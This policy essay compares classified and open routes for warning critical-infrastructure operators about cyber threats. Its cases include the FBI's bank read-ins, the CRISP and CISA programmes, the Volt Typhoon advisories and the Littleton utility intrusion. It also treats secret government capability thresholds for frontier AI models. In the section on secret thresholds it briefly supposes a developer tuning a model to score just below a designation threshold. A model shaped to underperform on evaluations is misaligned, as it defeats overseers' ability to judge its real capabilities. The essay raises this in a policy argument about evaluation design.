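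A read-in gives someone access to a particular secret for a short time. In April 2013, after a long series of attacks on banks' websites, the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances. The executives went to more than 40 FBI offices and joined a classified video conference about who was behind the attacks. According to the inspectors general, the FBI still allows short-term access after a shortened background check.

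This cuts the wait from months to days. It works best for executives who control budgets, because once they have seen the evidence they can approve spending without explaining every detail to their staff. It helps engineers much less, because they still can't discuss the briefing with the supplier. The FBI also has to know whom to invite, and it authorised only 31 ordinary clearances for this kind of sharing in two years.

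### Checking a utility's traffic against secrets

Electric utilities can benefit from classified information without receiving it. Under the industry's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), a device at the edge of a utility's network sends data about the traffic to a national laboratory, where analysts compare it with classified information about foreign hackers. If something matches, the utility can get an unclassified alert about its own computers without needing to know how the government learned that an address was hostile.

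The electricity sector's ISAC runs the programme with the Department of Energy. Michael Ball, the head of that ISAC, told Congress that participants serve more than 90% of American electricity customers, and that companies outside the programme get some of its findings through the ISAC's portal (*Testimony of Michael Ball*, 2025).

GAO reported that only 68 companies had joined by June 2022, out of more than 3,000 eligible in electricity, oil and gas. Behr (2016), in *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*, had already found that more than a thousand smaller utilities lacked the money or skills to take part. Companies pay a fee, according to the E-ISAC (2026). Since 2018 the Department of Energy has provided about $3 million a year to help some small utilities join.

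Besides the obstacle of money, some utilities had concerns about the programme, according to E&E News' *Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise*. The programme is one of the few government-linked efforts to scan private American networks.

CISA tried something similar with its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme, which compared operators' traffic with classified and unclassified indicators. Only about 15 organisations had joined by October 2022. CISA closed the programme in December 2023 and stopped sharing classified indicators altogether, because it had concluded that sharing them cost more in technology and staff than the successes justified.

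The two programmes used the same basic idea, so secret indicators can't be the whole reason one survived. A trusted industry body runs the electricity programme, and its analysts search the pooled traffic of many utilities for patterns that no single company would see. That pooling may account for much of the programme's value, and it would work without classified data.

### The Volt Typhoon advisories

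Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state hacking group that breaks into infrastructure and stays there, apparently so that China could disrupt services in a future conflict. It mostly uses tools built into Windows, so it leaves few malicious files for security software to detect.

Ball dates the group's activity to mid-2021, though it later turned out to have started earlier. He says CRISP began reporting on it to the Department of Energy and participating utilities in October 2022. Microsoft and the Five Eyes agencies disclosed it publicly on 24 May 2023, seven months later.

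Secrecy may not explain all of the seven-month delay. The *New York Times* reported that Microsoft and American intelligence agencies detected the group's intrusions on Guam in about February 2023. If they understood the traffic only then, analysts had spent much of the earlier time working out what it meant, and the public waited about another three months for the warning.

The advisory listed the commands the intruders typed and the traces these leave in a computer's logs, so a defender anywhere could search for them. On 7 February 2024 the agencies published a second advisory, which confirmed that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had been inside some of them for at least five years. The agencies told operators to update internet-facing systems, use login methods that resist phishing, store logs centrally and replace unsupported equipment.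 They also published a guide to spotting intruders who use a computer's own tools.

The case of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, shows the limits of that openness. In November 2023 the FBI called the utility to say that hackers were in its network. The security company Dragos, which worked with the utility, found that Volt Typhoon had been there for more than 300 days. The first advisory had been public for about half of that time. The utility needed someone to tell it that its network was affected, and the FBI could do that without revealing a secret.

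The utilities in CRISP had an earlier chance to act. Ball says the early reports let the sector protect itself, but he runs the programme and gives no figure for how many utilities found or removed an intruder because of it.

### A secret threshold for AI models

A company's tests of its own model start out unclassified, because classification rules apply only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. OpenAI can therefore publish how often its model broke into a test network. If the NSA runs the same model through the classified tests that the June order called for, the government owns the score and can classify it.

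Anyone who repeats classified information in a new document has to carry over its marking, so a memo that includes both the NSA's score and OpenAI's published results is classified too. OpenAI can still publish its own numbers, but an employee who knows the NSA's score can't say whether it matches them.

Rosen and O'Brien point out that the order doesn't settle which factors make a model a "covered frontier model" or how much the public will learn about those factors. If the threshold stays secret, developers, operators and other agencies each lose something different.

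A developer can't plan around a classified capability threshold it doesn't know. If it knew that the threshold was, say, breaking into a hardened network in half of all attempts, it could test for this during training and bring in defenders early. Otherwise it has to ask the government, and may not get an answer until shortly before a planned launch. A small developer with no staff who hold security clearances might be told the result without the reasons.

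If an operator such as a hospital hears nothing about a new model, it can't tell whether the NSA tested the model and found it harmless, the developer never submitted it, or the finding is secret. OpenAI's public "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra was more useful to operators than a secret designation, even though OpenAI was rating its own product.

Classification denies rival agencies the chance to show that the NSA is wrong. CISA's director advises on designations, but the agency's regional advisers may never see the reasons for them. Testers at CAISI could dispute a result only if they were allowed to see how the NSA reached it. A state centre such as California's would have to keep relying on the developer's claims.

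The test questions have to be secret, because they would be useless if developers knew them. But examiners routinely publish the pass mark while keeping the questions secret. The best argument for hiding the pass mark too is that a developer might tune a model to score just below it. That argument is weak while the framework is voluntary, because a developer that wants to avoid designation can decline to submit the model. It would be much stronger if Congress made testing compulsory.

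Foreign governments would probably learn little from a threshold described in plain words. They could learn more from the detailed scores, since a list of the defences that a model beat on classified systems would show an attacker where those systems are weak.

### One warning by two routes

Suppose a developer tells the government that its unreleased model can take over a common make of pump controller if the controller is reachable over the internet. A rural water utility uses one of these controllers and has two employees and an outside contractor who looks after its computers. In the following timeline, the 30 days of testing and the week for a tearline come from the June order and the intelligence agencies' rules. The other durations are guesses.

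| Step | Classified route | Open route |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the government | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Government finishes its tests | Day 30 | Day 14 |
| CISA has a version it can use publicly | Day 37 | Day 14 |
| CISA publishes advice for water utilities | Day 51 | Day 21 |
| The utility's manager reads it | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| The contractor takes the controller off the internet | Day 74 | Day 44 |

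If the developer releases the model on day 60, the utility on the classified route is exposed for two weeks, while the one on the open route has 16 days to spare. Most of the difference comes from the longer tests, which an agency could also run in the open. If testing took 14 days on both routes, the classified one would finish on day 58, two days before the release. Secrecy itself adds two weeks: one for the tearline and one for CISA to check its draft with the NSA.

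The vague wording of a classified warning could do more harm than the delay. In an open report, the manager might read that the model took over this make of pump controller in eight attempts out of ten, but a notice sent by the classified route might contain only the advice to "review remote access to industrial equipment". If the manager doesn't realise that this includes the pump controller, they won't call the contractor at all.

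Giving the manager a clearance instead would take much longer. If a federal official nominated the manager on day 30, a Secret clearance would come through on day 227 on average, and the manager still couldn't show the report to the contractor.

### Whether open warnings help attackers

Defenders of secrecy reply that attackers read public warnings too. After May 2023, Volt Typhoon could see exactly which commands defenders were searching for. Ball described the group as still active in December 2025, and in June 2026 WaterISAC listed a notice about suspicious activity linked to it on infrastructure in Utah. That notice was unclassified but restricted to members, so water utilities outside WaterISAC couldn't read it.

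The group may have changed its methods after the advisory, and the agencies may have lost track of some intrusions as a result. Outsiders can't rule this out, because any evidence would probably be secret. But the agencies published a second, more detailed advisory less than nine months later, which they would have been unlikely to do if the first had seriously harmed their work.

In *Unveiling Public Safety*, Pfaff and Ripley (2024) make the broader case for releasing intelligence, writing from inside the government's intelligence university. Their examples include warnings of terrorism and of Russia's plan to invade Ukraine. These are successes, so they don't show how often an agency has lost a source because of a release.

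Whether an assessment of an AI model should be classified depends mostly on whether attackers can already use the model. If the model is on public sale, a criminal can buy an account and find out what it does, so secrecy mainly keeps the information from defenders, such as a hospital that has nobody to run the tests. If the model is unreleased, an open warning might prompt a hostile state to try to steal it or to spend more on building its own. That is a good reason for secrecy, but only until the developer releases the model or a rival matches it.

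Under existing classification rules, an official who classifies something can name an event that ends the secrecy. The NSA could mark its finding about a model for release on the day the model goes on sale, and keep only the test questions and any unfixed flaws secret after that.
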